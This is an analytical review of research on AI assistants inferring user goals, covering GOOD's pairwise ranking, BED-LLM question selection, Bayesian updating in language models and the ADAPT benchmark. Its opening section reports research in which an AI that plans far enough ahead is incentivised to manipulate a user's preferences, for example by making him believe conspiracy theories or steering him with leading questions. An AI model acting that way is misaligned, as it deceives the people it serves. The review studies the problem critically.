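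*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which an AI's actions can change how a person judges its later actions. In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one scores −100, because he judges it by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100. If an AI adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so if it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to make him a believer.

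They also prove a more general result for two possible reward functions, where the person can change from the first to the second but not back. If the AI could, in the long run, please the changed person more than it could ever please the original one, it will bring about the change if it plans far enough ahead. The open-universe reward has the same structure as Bob's ratings, because the goals active at each moment determine the reward for that moment.

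The researchers could reply that GOOD doesn't maximise this reward. The formula defines success, but the algorithm never computes the reward, and nobody trained the system on it. The language models choose a few actions at a time from a prompt. This is a good answer to the fear that GOOD itself would carry out a long campaign of persuasion, but it would not apply to a later system trained on the open-universe reward.

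Planning only a short way ahead is also an incomplete defence. Carroll and colleagues find that it rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out or to bring a reward, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Their example is clickbait, which a recommender that looks one step ahead always shows because the user's disappointment comes later. A leading question such as "You don't mind ordinary butter, do you?" could also remove an awkward goal in one turn.

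Serving a different version of the user brings other problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find flaws in all of them. If the robot served the user's initial goals, it would ignore the dairy allergy she mentioned later. If it served her final goals, it would have an incentive to talk her into easy ones. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only when every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as inaction, which rules out every action in some of their examples.

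To avoid manipulation, a robot would have to distinguish between a user who discovers a preference and one who gives in. The transcripts could look much the same whether someone drops "no dairy" because she remembers that her allergic guest isn't coming or because the robot has asked her about it twice.

### What questions do to the person who answers them

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with a language model temporarily moved people's value priorities towards personal concerns. This happened even though the researchers had prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to help people think through a dilemma without recommending an action or promoting a value. A comparison group read AI-written text but could not reply to it. The effect may be smaller when someone is ordering a cake, which takes less reflection than a dilemma.

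*The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) raises, as a question for future experiments, whether people with similar aims might end up wanting different things because an AI showed them its proposals in a different order. If so, two robots that made the same suggestions in different orders could each describe a user's final goals correctly, but the cake she ended up with would depend on which robot she had used.

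*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how questions affect people's attention. In the study, 180 people worked on everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner. An assistant asked half of the people two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

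People were more likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered. The faulty recommendations still respected the answers they had given. For example, an assistant might follow someone's wish to install the lock themselves but miss the one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a completed exchange makes people feel the assistant has understood them, even on matters they didn't discuss.

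This matters for GOOD because it relies on the user to catch mistakes, and asks for confirmation before it buys the basket. A person who has just answered several questions about a dairy-free cake may approve a basket with butter in it. In the experiments, the external simulator's prompt included the user profile and an invitation to interrupt if something was wrong, which probably made it more careful than most people are.

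### From a list of goals to an action

In the 2024 system, a candidate goal could be a single action, so two things the user wanted could compete with each other. In GOOD, a candidate goal is a list of up to eight wishes, such as "vanilla cake, serves 12, no dairy", and the wishes can be vague or specific. A placeholder called "Baseline" replaces "Unspecified".

Each round begins with a language model choosing what to do. In the shop, it can search the inventory, change the basket, ask for confirmation, buy the basket or talk to the user. The 2024 system, by contrast, asked a question in every round. If the model chooses to talk, one prompt picks a topic using the candidate goals and their scores, and another turns the topic into a question.

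Next, a language model reads the transcript and proposes a few candidates that differ from the existing ones. GOOD also prunes the list. A model looks for candidates that are irrelevant, unsafe or nearly identical to others, and the program drops any candidate that has lost too many comparisons.

If the robot has just talked to the user, the program compares a random 30% of the possible pairs of candidate goals. With ten candidates, that is about 14 of 45 pairs. For each pair, a language model reads the transcript and judges whether the first candidate is more likely, the second is more likely, both are equally likely or both are equally unlikely. If it picks one candidate, that candidate gets 2 points counted as wins and the other gets 2 points counted as losses. A tie is worth 1 point.

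The program turns a candidate's points into a *Beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Here the number is the candidate's chance of winning a comparison. With $W$ points for wins and $L$ for losses, the distribution is $\text{Beta}(W+1,\,L+1)$, and its mean and variance are

$$m = \frac{W+1}{W+L+2} \qquad\qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{W+L+3}$$

GOOD counts a candidate as certain enough to act on if the mean is at least 0.85 and the variance is at most 0.02.

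| Results so far | Mean | Variance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.083 | Wait |
| One decisive win | 0.75 | 0.038 | Wait |
| Two decisive wins | 0.83 | 0.020 | Wait |
| Three decisive wins | 0.875 | 0.012 | Act |
| Three decisive wins and one loss | 0.70 | 0.019 | Wait |
| Eight decisive wins and one loss | 0.85 | 0.006 | Act |

A candidate that has never lost needs three wins, but one with a single loss needs eight. If each win counted once instead of twice, an unbeaten candidate would need five.

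The variance limit has no effect, because every candidate that reaches the required mean of 0.85 also meets the variance limit. A candidate with no losses needs at least 5 points to reach that mean, and its variance is then about 0.015, which is below the limit. A candidate with losses needs many more points, which reduce the variance further. In the 2026 version, the researchers tried other values for both limits on one of the grocery profiles and kept these because they gave a high score at a lower cost. The variance limit could matter if the mean limit were lower. With a mean limit of 0.80, for instance, it would stop a candidate with 3 points and no losses.

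### What the certainty score means

The cake's mean of 0.875 estimates how often it beats the other candidates on the list, not the probability that the cake is what the user wants. The means of different candidates don't add up to one, which is useful when several descriptions of the user are true at once. But a win over an absurd candidate counts as much as a win over a close rival.

Suppose the user has asked for a dairy-free vanilla cake. A vanilla cake with butter icing would easily beat a chocolate cake, a fruit salad and a beef stew, and three such wins would be enough for the robot to buy butter. A comparison with the dairy-free version would expose the mistake, but each round has only a 30% chance of including that pair. After three rounds, there is a 34% chance that the model has never compared the two. A ranking method that adjusts for the strength of the opponents, as chess ratings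 do, would make this mistake less often.

The comparisons aren't independent evidence either. The pseudocode never resets the points, which suggests that they accumulate over the conversation. If so, a model that judges a similar pair in three rounds reads mostly the same transcript each time, but the program treats its answers as three separate observations, so one remark about vanilla could be counted several times.

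Old points are a particular problem when goals change, which is the situation the framework is meant to handle. Suppose a chocolate cake candidate loses twice while the user is asking for vanilla, and the user then switches to chocolate. The old candidate would need 14 decisive wins, with no further losses, to reach 0.85. The system can avoid this delay if a language model proposes a new chocolate candidate with no losses. Scores fall more quickly, and one decisive loss takes an unbeaten vanilla candidate with five wins from 0.92 to 0.79.

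The researchers write that GOOD ensures the robot acts only when it is certain enough about a goal, but nothing in the program enforces this. The planning model receives a prompt containing the certain candidates, the uncertain ones, their scores and the whole transcript, with an instruction to act only on the certain ones.

### The simulated user leaves the inference step

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* describes GOOD in its abstract as prompting a language model "to simulate users with different complex intents" and using the responses for inference. The 2026 abstract also describes inference with simulated users. In the published comparison prompt, however, the model is given the transcript and two lists of goals and asked which list better represents what the human wants. The model doesn't play a user or estimate how probable the user's words would be.

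GOOD therefore no longer uses an internal user model to infer goals, although an external simulator still plays the user in the experiments. In the 2024 system's terms, GOOD has moved from a channel approach to a direct one. This is close to the "No Inference" version that role-play scoring had outperformed, except that the model now compares two candidates at a time.

The change lets the system work with commercial models that return only text. It also lets the model use common sense that a likelihood would not capture. For example, the prompt specifies that the better list should contain nothing dangerous to the user.

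However, when the model prefers an ordinary cake to a gluten-free one, nobody can tell whether it was responding to something the user said or to the fact that most cakes contain wheat. The model may also have biases unrelated to the user, such as favouring the longer list or the first one. Asking about each pair again in reverse order would reveal a bias towards the first list, but the pseudocode doesn't do this. And because GOOD no longer uses likelihoods, its results can't show whether role-play scoring works.

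### The results from 2025

The 2025 experiments used ten simulated shoppers and four simulated householders. Two of the householders wanted breakfast. The other two wanted help with a desk, and one found clutter distracting while the other found it inspiring. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the robot's questions and the user's replies.

The researchers compared two versions of GOOD with a "full context" baseline, which kept no list of goals and planned from the whole conversation. The pairwise version used the comparisons described above. In the prompted version, a language model picked the single best candidate, and the planner received only that goal. The two versions therefore differed both in how they ranked goals and in how many they passed to the planner.

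Each method ran six times per profile, and a language-model judge scored each run three times. People recruited online rated some of the runs using the same rubrics. GPT-4.1-mini did the inference, planning and judging for the results in the table.

| Setting and method | Judge, all runs | Judge, runs that people rated | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery, full context | 75.5% | 76.2% | 65.1% |
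| Grocery, pairwise | 80.4% | 81.6% | 74.8% |
| Grocery, prompted | 84.1% | 83.8% | 76.8% |
| Household, full context | 31.5% | 29.1% | 43.8% |
| Household, pairwise | 66.4% | 75.9% | 63.5% |
| Household, prompted | 54.0% | 48.1% | 61.9% |

People rated both versions of GOOD above the baseline, by about 10 to 12 points in the shop and 18 to 20 in the household. In 2024, by contrast, human ratings showed no significant benefit from keeping a list of goals. The new planner can read the transcript as well as the goals, so it can use a remark about raisins even if the list omits it. The models and the rules for asking questions also changed, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these changes.

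The evidence for pairwise comparison is much weaker. In the shop, the prompted version, which asks the model for the best candidate, did slightly better. In the household, the judge put the pairwise version 28 points ahead, but people who rated the same runs put it less than 2 points ahead. When the researchers switched to o4-mini, a reasoning model, the judge put the pairwise version ahead in both settings, by about 4 points in the shop and 2 in the household. The prompted version lost its lead in the shop and scored the same as the baseline.

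The household results also depend partly on how the baseline failed. The researchers report that it often talked at great length, then repeated unhelpful actions and sometimes got stuck. A list of goals may have helped the planner keep track of what remained to be done, even if it didn't describe the user especially well. The scoring also favoured conversation, since responsiveness to feedback was one of the five parts of the household score and the breakfast rubric gave credit for casual conversation or a request for confirmation. The household test used only four profiles, down from five in 2024, and repeating the runs doesn't make up for that.

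The researchers justify using a language-model judge by its correlation with human ratings, which was 0.99 in the shop and 0.85 in the household. Both figures can be reproduced from the three method averages in each half of the table, so they show roughly that people and the judge both put the baseline last, not that they agreed about particular baskets. High correlations are also easy to get by chance with only three points. If the two sets of averages were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation at least as far from zero would occur about 8% of the time for the shop and 35% for the household.

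A second set of ratings, for conversation quality, shows that the judge is little help with close comparisons. The researchers write that people and the judge ranked the methods in the same order, but the two agreed only on the baseline's rank. In both settings, they disagreed about which version of GOOD was better. In the household, people gave the prompted version 88.6% and the pairwise one 87.2%, while the judge gave them 86.9% and 89.1%. In the shop, people preferred the pairwise version and the judge very slightly preferred the prompted one.

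### Code, newer models and missing goals

For the 2026 revision, the researchers increased the number of household profiles to ten and added two kinds of programming task. In the first, the agent writes Python functions for ten simulated users. Five of them want the same function, which finds the multiples of a given number within a range, but as with the cake, they differ in how they want it done. One wants a long comment at the end of every line, and another wants as few lines as possible.

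The other programming task uses five bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each bug takes less than 15 minutes to fix and involves a single file. The simulated developers are less cooperative than the shoppers. Some answer in under 15 words and ignore every question after the first, and one answers questions only before the work starts.

The newer agents use small models from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 families. In most configurations, the smallest model compares candidate goals and a larger one plans the actions. The researchers also added a baseline that plans from a summary of the conversation.

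They replaced the judge's overall impression of a basket with a formula. Required ingredients make up 40% of the score, useful ones 20%, extras 10% and the absence of forbidden items 30%. One forbidden item reduces the last part from 10 points to 3. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but it treats allergies leniently. One shopper, Ben, is allergic to gluten and wants a chocolate lava cake. Suppose the agent buys everything on his list except that it chooses wheat flour instead of gluten-free. It gets four of the five required ingredients, full marks for useful ingredients and extras, and 3 out of 10 for forbidden items:

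$$0.4 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 3 = 7.1$$

The basket scores 7 out of 10 even though Ben can't eat the cake. The rubrics also assume that each shopper has one right list of ingredients. For a shopper who wants a cosy mid-century dinner, a basket loses points unless it contains a whole chicken, ground beef and bacon, though most people would settle for one of them.

A test of the ranking step gave the most informative new result. The system ranked the right goal correctly 100% of the time when that goal was on the list, but every method scored about 33% when it could be missing.

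This suggests that choosing between goals is now easier than getting the right one onto the list. No ranking method can pick a goal that isn't listed, and pairwise comparison handled a missing correct goal no better than the alternatives did. Like "Unspecified" in 2024, the placeholder can lose to a wrong goal that fits what the user has said, even though in principle it should win whenever every real candidate is wrong. For example, it can lose to an ordinary cake when the woman hasn't mentioned her gluten allergy.

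A language model proposes candidate goals from the transcript, so the candidates depend on what the user has already mentioned and what the model adds. An unmentioned allergy gets onto the list only if the model includes it or the robot asks a question that brings it up. For users with such an allergy, proposing a few candidates with common dietary restrictions would probably help more than a better formula for counting wins.

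### Are written goals a good explanation?

The researchers also argue that written goals make a robot easier to understand. This is plausible, and one of the approach's main attractions. Someone who sees "vanilla cake, serves 12" on a screen can notice that "no dairy" is missing and say so, whereas nobody could spot that omission in a reward model's weights.

Their measurements don't test this, however. In the 2026 version, a language-model judge gives each system two scores out of 10, one for how well the conversation justifies each change to the list of goals and one for how clearly the robot's actions follow from its goals. For GOOD, the judge receives the list of goals, their scores, and every addition and removal. The baselines keep no list, so the judge receives none of this for them. Under its instructions, the absence of explicit reasoning is "itself a failure of interpretability",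 so the baselines score badly by design. A fairer comparison would have the baselines write down the user's goals before acting, which would take one extra sentence in the prompt.

A readable list of goals can also be the wrong explanation for what the robot does. GOOD's planner receives the transcript as well as the goals, so it might leave out the butter because of something the user said in round two, even if "no dairy" never appeared on the list. An experimenter could test whether the list guides the robot by changing a goal, keeping the transcript the same and checking whether the actions change.

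It would also help to know whether people can use the list, for example to predict what the robot will do next or to find a mistake before the robot buys anything. In the 2025 paper, the researchers leave such studies, including ones in which people correct the goals, to future work. Given what Zheng and colleagues found, such a study should check whether people still read the list carefully after the robot has asked them several questions.

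## Choosing questions, and whether language models update beliefs correctly

In GOOD, a language model picks the topic of the next question after reading the candidate goals and their scores, but the program never calculates how much the robot would learn from the answer. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) treats each question as an experiment and calculates its *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal on average. It then asks the question with the highest gain, using an existing language model without changing its weights.

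### How much a question can tell the robot

*Entropy* measures the uncertainty in a belief:

$$H[P(g)] = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g)$$

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits, and a robot that is certain of the goal has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question $x$ is the current entropy minus the entropy that the robot expects to have left after hearing the answer $y$:

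$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[P(g)] - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,H[P(g \mid x, y)]$$

Suppose the robot considers four cakes equally likely: ordinary chocolate, gluten-free chocolate, ordinary vanilla and ordinary lemon. It can ask one of two questions, and the user will answer truthfully.

| Question | After "yes" | After "no" | Expected entropy left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want chocolate?" | 2 goals, 1 bit | 2 goals, 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
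| "Should it be gluten-free?" | 1 goal, 0 bits | 3 goals, 1.58 bits | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

The chocolate question has the higher expected information gain, even though a mistake about gluten could make the user ill. Expected information gain treats all uncertainty alike, whereas value of information takes into account what the robot will do with the answer.

The same quantity can also be written in terms of the answers:

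$$\text{EIG}(x) = H[P(y \mid x)] - \sum_g P(g)\,H[P(y \mid g, x)]$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the robot knew the goal. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about ice cream to learn someone's taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing the person's taste in films wouldn't make it easier, so the two terms are equal and the gain is zero. In the kitchen, if people answer the chocolate question in line with their goal only 80% of the time, perhaps because many would be happy with either, the second term rises and the question's gain falls from 1 bit to 0.28. The gluten question then becomes the better choice.

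Earlier methods usually left the second term out. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) started from a finite list of items, used a language model to decide which items each possible answer would rule out, and chose the question expected to leave the least entropy. They assumed that a person who wanted a given item could answer each question in only one way. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) took a simpler approach in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, where the model asks people about their preferences without explicitly calculating what it would learn. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) used the language model only to propose features, and left the probabilities to a conventional statistical model, which learns how much the user cares about each feature from their choices between pairs of options. The robot arm learned from pushes in a similar way, except that a designer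 chose its features. Choudhury and colleagues consider Handa and colleagues' method a good choice for well-defined problems but difficult to extend to large, open-ended sets of goals.

### Which probabilities to trust

To calculate the gain, BED-LLM needs a joint probability for each pair of goal and answer. A language model can supply it in two ways, which generally give different values.

Suppose a model gives a 10% probability that someone who asks for a cake wants it gluten-free, and a 90% probability that such a person would say yes to "Are there any foods you avoid?" Multiplying these gives a 9% probability that a user both wants a gluten-free cake and says yes. The other way is to start with the answer. The same model might give a 30% probability that any user says yes, and a 20% probability that a user who has said yes wants a gluten-free cake. That makes 6%. (These numbers are invented.)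 In general, for a language model,

$$P(g)\,P(y \mid g, x) \neq P(y \mid x)\,P(g \mid x, y)$$

Bayes' rule requires the two sides to be equal, but a language model's training doesn't guarantee that they are. The designer must therefore choose between a *prior–likelihood* model, on the left, and a *data–estimation* model, on the right.

BED-LLM uses the left side and relies on the language model to predict answers for a person with a known goal. Its questions have only a few possible answers, so the model can give a sensible probability for each. The right side would require probabilities over goals, which can be paragraphs about a person's taste. Uncertainty over paragraphs is hard to measure, partly because two wordings of the same taste count as different outcomes.

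Choudhury and colleagues don't rely on the model's own starting belief, because when they drew 200 guesses from it in a game of 20 Questions, most named one of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. They also don't rely on the model to take earlier answers into account. After the answerer had confirmed that the person was male and associated with civil rights, GPT-4o-mini's list of candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

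BED-LLM therefore builds its belief in several steps. In 20 Questions, it first asks the model for a varied list of candidates in a single response, which gives more diversity than separate requests. For each candidate, the model then plays a person thinking of it, and the program looks up the probability of every answer so far. It drops the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. Candidates from the previous round stay if they fit the newest answer. The program repeats the process up to three times to reach at least 15 candidates, then gives them all the same probability. The model then proposes 15 questions, and the program asks the one with the highest gain.

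This is an internal user model, as in the role-play scoring of 2024, but the prompt leaves out the earlier conversation. When Choudhury and colleagues added the conversation, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, with an average drop of 4.5 percentage points across all 15. A household robot couldn't always leave the conversation out, though, because a reply such as "the second one" can't be understood without it.

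### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, a second copy of the same model was given the target and answered the questions. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, and the questioner did not have access to these lists. The table gives the percentage of targets that GPT-4o identified by the end of the game.

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
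|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks questions | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| Model reasons in writing, then asks | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Question that splits the candidates most evenly | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM without the second term | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM with data–estimation | 70 | 55 | 26 |
| BED-LLM with the model judging which question is best | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without filtering | 25 | 52 | 19 |

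BED-LLM beat simple prompting for all six models on all three sets of targets. The average improvement is 40 percentage points in the full results table, although the paper's introduction gives 37.4. The version without filtering did worst on animals and things, where it scored below simple prompting. Calculating a question's information gain is of little use if the candidates contradict what the user has already said.

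The improvement requires more computing time. With Qwen2.5-72B, a run through all the animals took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for simple prompting. Data–estimation took more than 41 hours because it had to score complete candidates instead of short answers.

A second experiment, on film recommendations, is closer to what an assistant robot must do. OpenAI's o3 turned the ratings of 200 real MovieLens users into paragraphs about their tastes, and a language model played each user and answered five multiple-choice questions. The questioner then recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in 20 Questions. It was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were models from different families. This is encouraging because a real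 user also differs from the questioner's internal model, but no people took part in the experiment.

Choudhury and colleagues prefer the left side of the equation because the answers in their problems are simpler than the goals. They say the right side may be better when the goals are simpler than the answers. This is often true in open conversation, where a robot might have ten candidate goals while the user can reply with any sentence. GOOD is closer to the right side, since its language model reads the transcript and judges which goal is more likely. The robot then depends on the model to update beliefs correctly from a conversation, which BED-LLM was designed to avoid relying on.

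### Comparing models with exact Bayesian beliefs

*From Prompts to Posteriors* tests that ability in two settings. In the first, models played 20 Questions with 40 target animals. The researchers obtained a belief by having the model judge how well each candidate fitted the whole history of answers. They then calculated what the belief should have been by multiplying the probabilities that the same model gave to the individual answers. Comparing the two measures whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, so a model that is consistently wrong about animals could still do well.

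The second setting, ProteinWorld, has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model. Each of its five worlds contains eight invented proteins and six possible experiments. The prompt supplies the starting probabilities and all the formulas, and the model has to work out how likely each protein is after seeing the results. In both settings the researchers measured the error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

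$$D = \sum_g P_{\text{exact}}(g)\,\log_2\frac{P_{\text{exact}}(g)}{P_{\text{model}}(g)}$$

It is zero when the two beliefs match and becomes very large when the model almost rules out something the exact calculation leaves open.

A small example with four proteins shows a typical error. After one measurement, the exact probabilities of the two remaining possibilities were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, gave 64.3% and 35.7% when it answered immediately, a divergence of 0.46 bits. It identified the more likely possibility but gave it far too low a probability. When it could reason in writing first, it gave the exact figures.

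In the full experiments, all five models that answered without reasoning diverged substantially within a few questions or measurements. By the end, they assigned the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments did. The weaker models finished 20 Questions with close to 0% accuracy.

Reasoning removed most of these errors. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions about animals, and matched the exact agent throughout the simpler version of ProteinWorld. (In 20 Questions, only the reasoning models stated their probabilities in words, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. In ProteinWorld, all the models wrote out their probabilities.)

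A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one, but it could not run code and made up the results. It gave one protein a probability of 85%, when the correct value was about 26%. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and gave the same protein 27%.

The researchers repeated the BED-LLM experiment on animals with three recent reasoning models. They used a single prompt that asked the model to list possible animals, think of up to ten questions and ask the most informative one. This worked as well as BED-LLM, and in some cases better. Much of the benefit measured in 2025 therefore came from correcting weaknesses that newer models no longer have in this game. The benefit may remain for user preferences, which the researchers didn't test. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) also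 found that extended reasoning mainly helped models draw conclusions from evidence, and had only limited benefits for choosing what evidence to collect.

### Updating too little or too much

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) also found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule when updating on a series of flips from a biased coin. Their errors came mainly from poor starting beliefs, which supports replacing the model's prior, as BED-LLM does.

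Training can help as well. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes fine-tuning models to update their beliefs in this way, and *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines models trained with this method. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. One version of Gemma 2 9B had been trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the users' true choices. The first agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%, while the untrained model did little better than chance. The true choices may be worse training material because nobody could have known them in the early rounds. The Bayesian assistant's recommendations, even the wrong ones, teach a model what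 was reasonable to guess at that point.

When models depart from Bayes' rule, they don't all err in the same direction. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested models of up to about 15 billion parameters that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They measured, for example, how far the statement "I prefer reading social observers" moved a model from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen as the speaker's favourite author. They compared this with the change Bayes' rule requires, given the probabilities the model gave for a fan of each author making that statement. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but all of them updated too little, and the best value in the paper's table was 0.48 of the required change in log odds.

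In the earlier cake example, the remark "not the normal flour, please" was 50-to-1 evidence for the gluten-free goal and raised its probability from 11% to 86%. With only 0.48 of the required change, the remark would count as evidence of about 6.6 to 1, and the probability would rise to only 45%.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found the opposite problem in larger models trained to follow instructions. After watching a series of coin flips, these models often gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. They point to earlier work that links overconfidence to the training done after a model's initial training. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models also inferred more from new data than a rational agent would.

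Samanta and colleagues also tested models on a task closer to goal inference, using 50 film ratings to infer which of four types a user belonged to. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100, the distance between the model's belief and the exactly calculated one was 61 for the smallest models and 45 for Llama 70B. Some distance was unavoidable, because the exact calculation used more detailed information about each type. But a better belief about the user didn't reliably lead to better predictions of what the user would like. The larger models' predictions of the user's next rating were further from the exact ones, with a distance of 53 for Llama 70B and 28 for Llama 3B.

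Correct arithmetic can also give a bad result if the probabilities that go into it are wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tried several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some gave nearly exact Bayesian updates, but others that seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities don't describe the world accurately.

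A robot could have the same problem in the kitchen. The earlier example assumed that half of the people with an allergy would mention it, so a bare request lowered the probability of the gluten-free goal from 20% to 11%. If a language model's estimate were wrongly set at 95%, exact Bayesian updating would lower the probability to about 1%. ProteinWorld can't reveal this kind of error because the prompt supplies the correct probabilities, whereas a robot has to rely on a model's estimates of how people talk.

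### Acting at a fixed threshold

Suppose a robot acts as soon as it is 80% confident of a goal. If its probabilities are accurate, it will be right at least 80% of the time. With the errors above, the same threshold can make it act too late or too soon. In the protein example, Gemma without reasoning would have kept asking about an answer that was already 96.7% certain, and Gemini without code would have acted on an answer that was 26% likely.

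The threshold also depends on how the designer measures the model's beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that beliefs extracted from inside a model followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs it stated in words, at least in the early rounds. Later, the updates became smaller, which could keep a robot pursuing an old goal. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) reports that models' stated beliefs don't fully match their decisions, though the gap is small for the strongest models. A designer who switches to a new model, or from token probabilities to stated probabilities, would have to set the threshold again.

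Random errors do more harm when a robot compares its confidence with the threshold after every answer, because it will act the first time an error pushes its confidence over the threshold. If each round independently has a 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in ten rounds is about 40%. Exact Bayesian beliefs don't have this problem, because they remain accurate whenever the robot decides to stop.

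BED-LLM's filter gives all surviving candidates the same probability, so it provides only a coarse measure of confidence. Two survivors have 50% each and a single survivor has 100%, so any threshold between these values means acting only when one candidate is left. The filter also discards most of the information about how strongly the answers support each candidate. If one candidate gave each of five answers a probability of 0.9 and another gave each of them 0.3, Bayes' rule would favour the first by 243 to 1, but BED-LLM would treat them as equal. Acting on a wrong survivor uses up one question in 20 Questions, whereas a kitchen robot may have opened the flour before the mistake is discovered.

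A designer could instead choose the threshold from test conversations by checking how often the robot was right at each level of confidence. If the true success rate at one level is 80%, a hundred conversations at that level would estimate it with a standard error of 4 percentage points. These conversations should involve real people, since a simulated user may share the robot's mistakes. Even then, confidence that is accurate on average could lead to serious errors for some users. If 5% of users need gluten-free flour, a robot that is 95% confident in wheat flour for everyone will be right 95% of the time, but it will buy the wrong flour for every user who can't eat wheat.

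## Training on simulated users or reasoning with them: two methods on the same household tasks

A robot that acts once it is 95% confident treats every mistake alike, whether the result is a dull breakfast or an allergic reaction. To decide when to stop asking questions, designers can instead train a model on conversations with simulated users until it asks at the right moments, or have the robot estimate how useful each answer would be before it asks. Two groups of researchers tried these approaches on the same simulated breakfast tasks, which allows an unusually direct comparison of offline training with online inference.

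### Sixteen users and eight breakfasts

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent makes breakfast for someone whose preferences it doesn't know. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as preparing an omelette or making cereal and coffee, and 16 user profiles. Each profile has an average of 14.25 preferences, about 5.5 of which apply to any one task. One user avoids gluten and lactose, takes coffee without milk or sugar, wants drinks before food and insists that the milk goes into the bowl before the cereal. Another is vegan and eats at a standing desk.

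The kitchen exists only as text. The agent starts with a list of rooms and furniture and must search the cupboards to learn what is in them. The benchmark has 232 movable objects, including several kinds of milk, bread and tea, and each new scene leaves out some of them at random. The agent acts by writing commands, such as one to mix everything in a bowl to get omelette batter. Even with a limit of 82 cooking verbs, nearly 60,000 commands are valid at any moment.

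The agent can also ask the user anything. An external user simulator answers in the first person, based on the profile, and is prompted not to help the agent find things.

Each preference comes with a short Python function that checks what the agent did and returns "satisfied", "violated" or "inapplicable". The score is the share of applicable preferences that the agent satisfied. If the agent never makes the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated. The functions return the same result every time for the same actions, unlike the language-model judge that first scored GOOD's baskets. But like GOOD's reward, the score weights all preferences equally, whether they concern gluten or the order of milk and cereal.

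For comparison, an agent that never asked questions satisfied 28.6% of preferences. An agent with the whole profile in its prompt satisfied only 65.5%, so it missed more than a third of the preferences even though it had been given them. For example, it would fetch the butter and toast the bread but fail to butter the toast.

### Training a model to ask

Patel and colleagues also propose Reflection-DPO, a form of offline preference learning in which simulated users and a better-informed model, rather than human judges, supply all the data.

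A student model makes breakfast without seeing the user's profile. At each step, a teacher model that has the profile proposes the next action. The student can't just copy the teacher, because the teacher puts almonds on the cereal without asking, and the student has read nothing about almonds. When the researchers trained a student on the teacher's actions alone, it satisfied 16.5% of new users' preferences, well below the agent that never asked, presumably because the student had learned to act confidently on information it didn't have.

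The method therefore adds a reflection step. A prompt shows the student both actions and asks for a question that would have helped it predict the teacher's. Language models tend to produce a question whether or not one is needed, so the program measures how useful it is:

$$\Delta_q = P_s(a^t \mid q, x) - P_s(a^t \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the history so far, $q$ is the question and $a^t$ is the teacher's action. $P_s$ is the probability the student gives that action, averaged over its tokens. Suppose the student gives "add almonds" a probability of 0.05, and this rises to 0.60 after "Would you like any toppings?" The gain of 0.55 is large, so the question becomes a training example. A question about the temperature of the stove would leave the probability near 0.05, and the program would reject it. (The published formula lists only the question. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted the method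 to another task, they included the user's answer as well, which is where most of the help should come from.)

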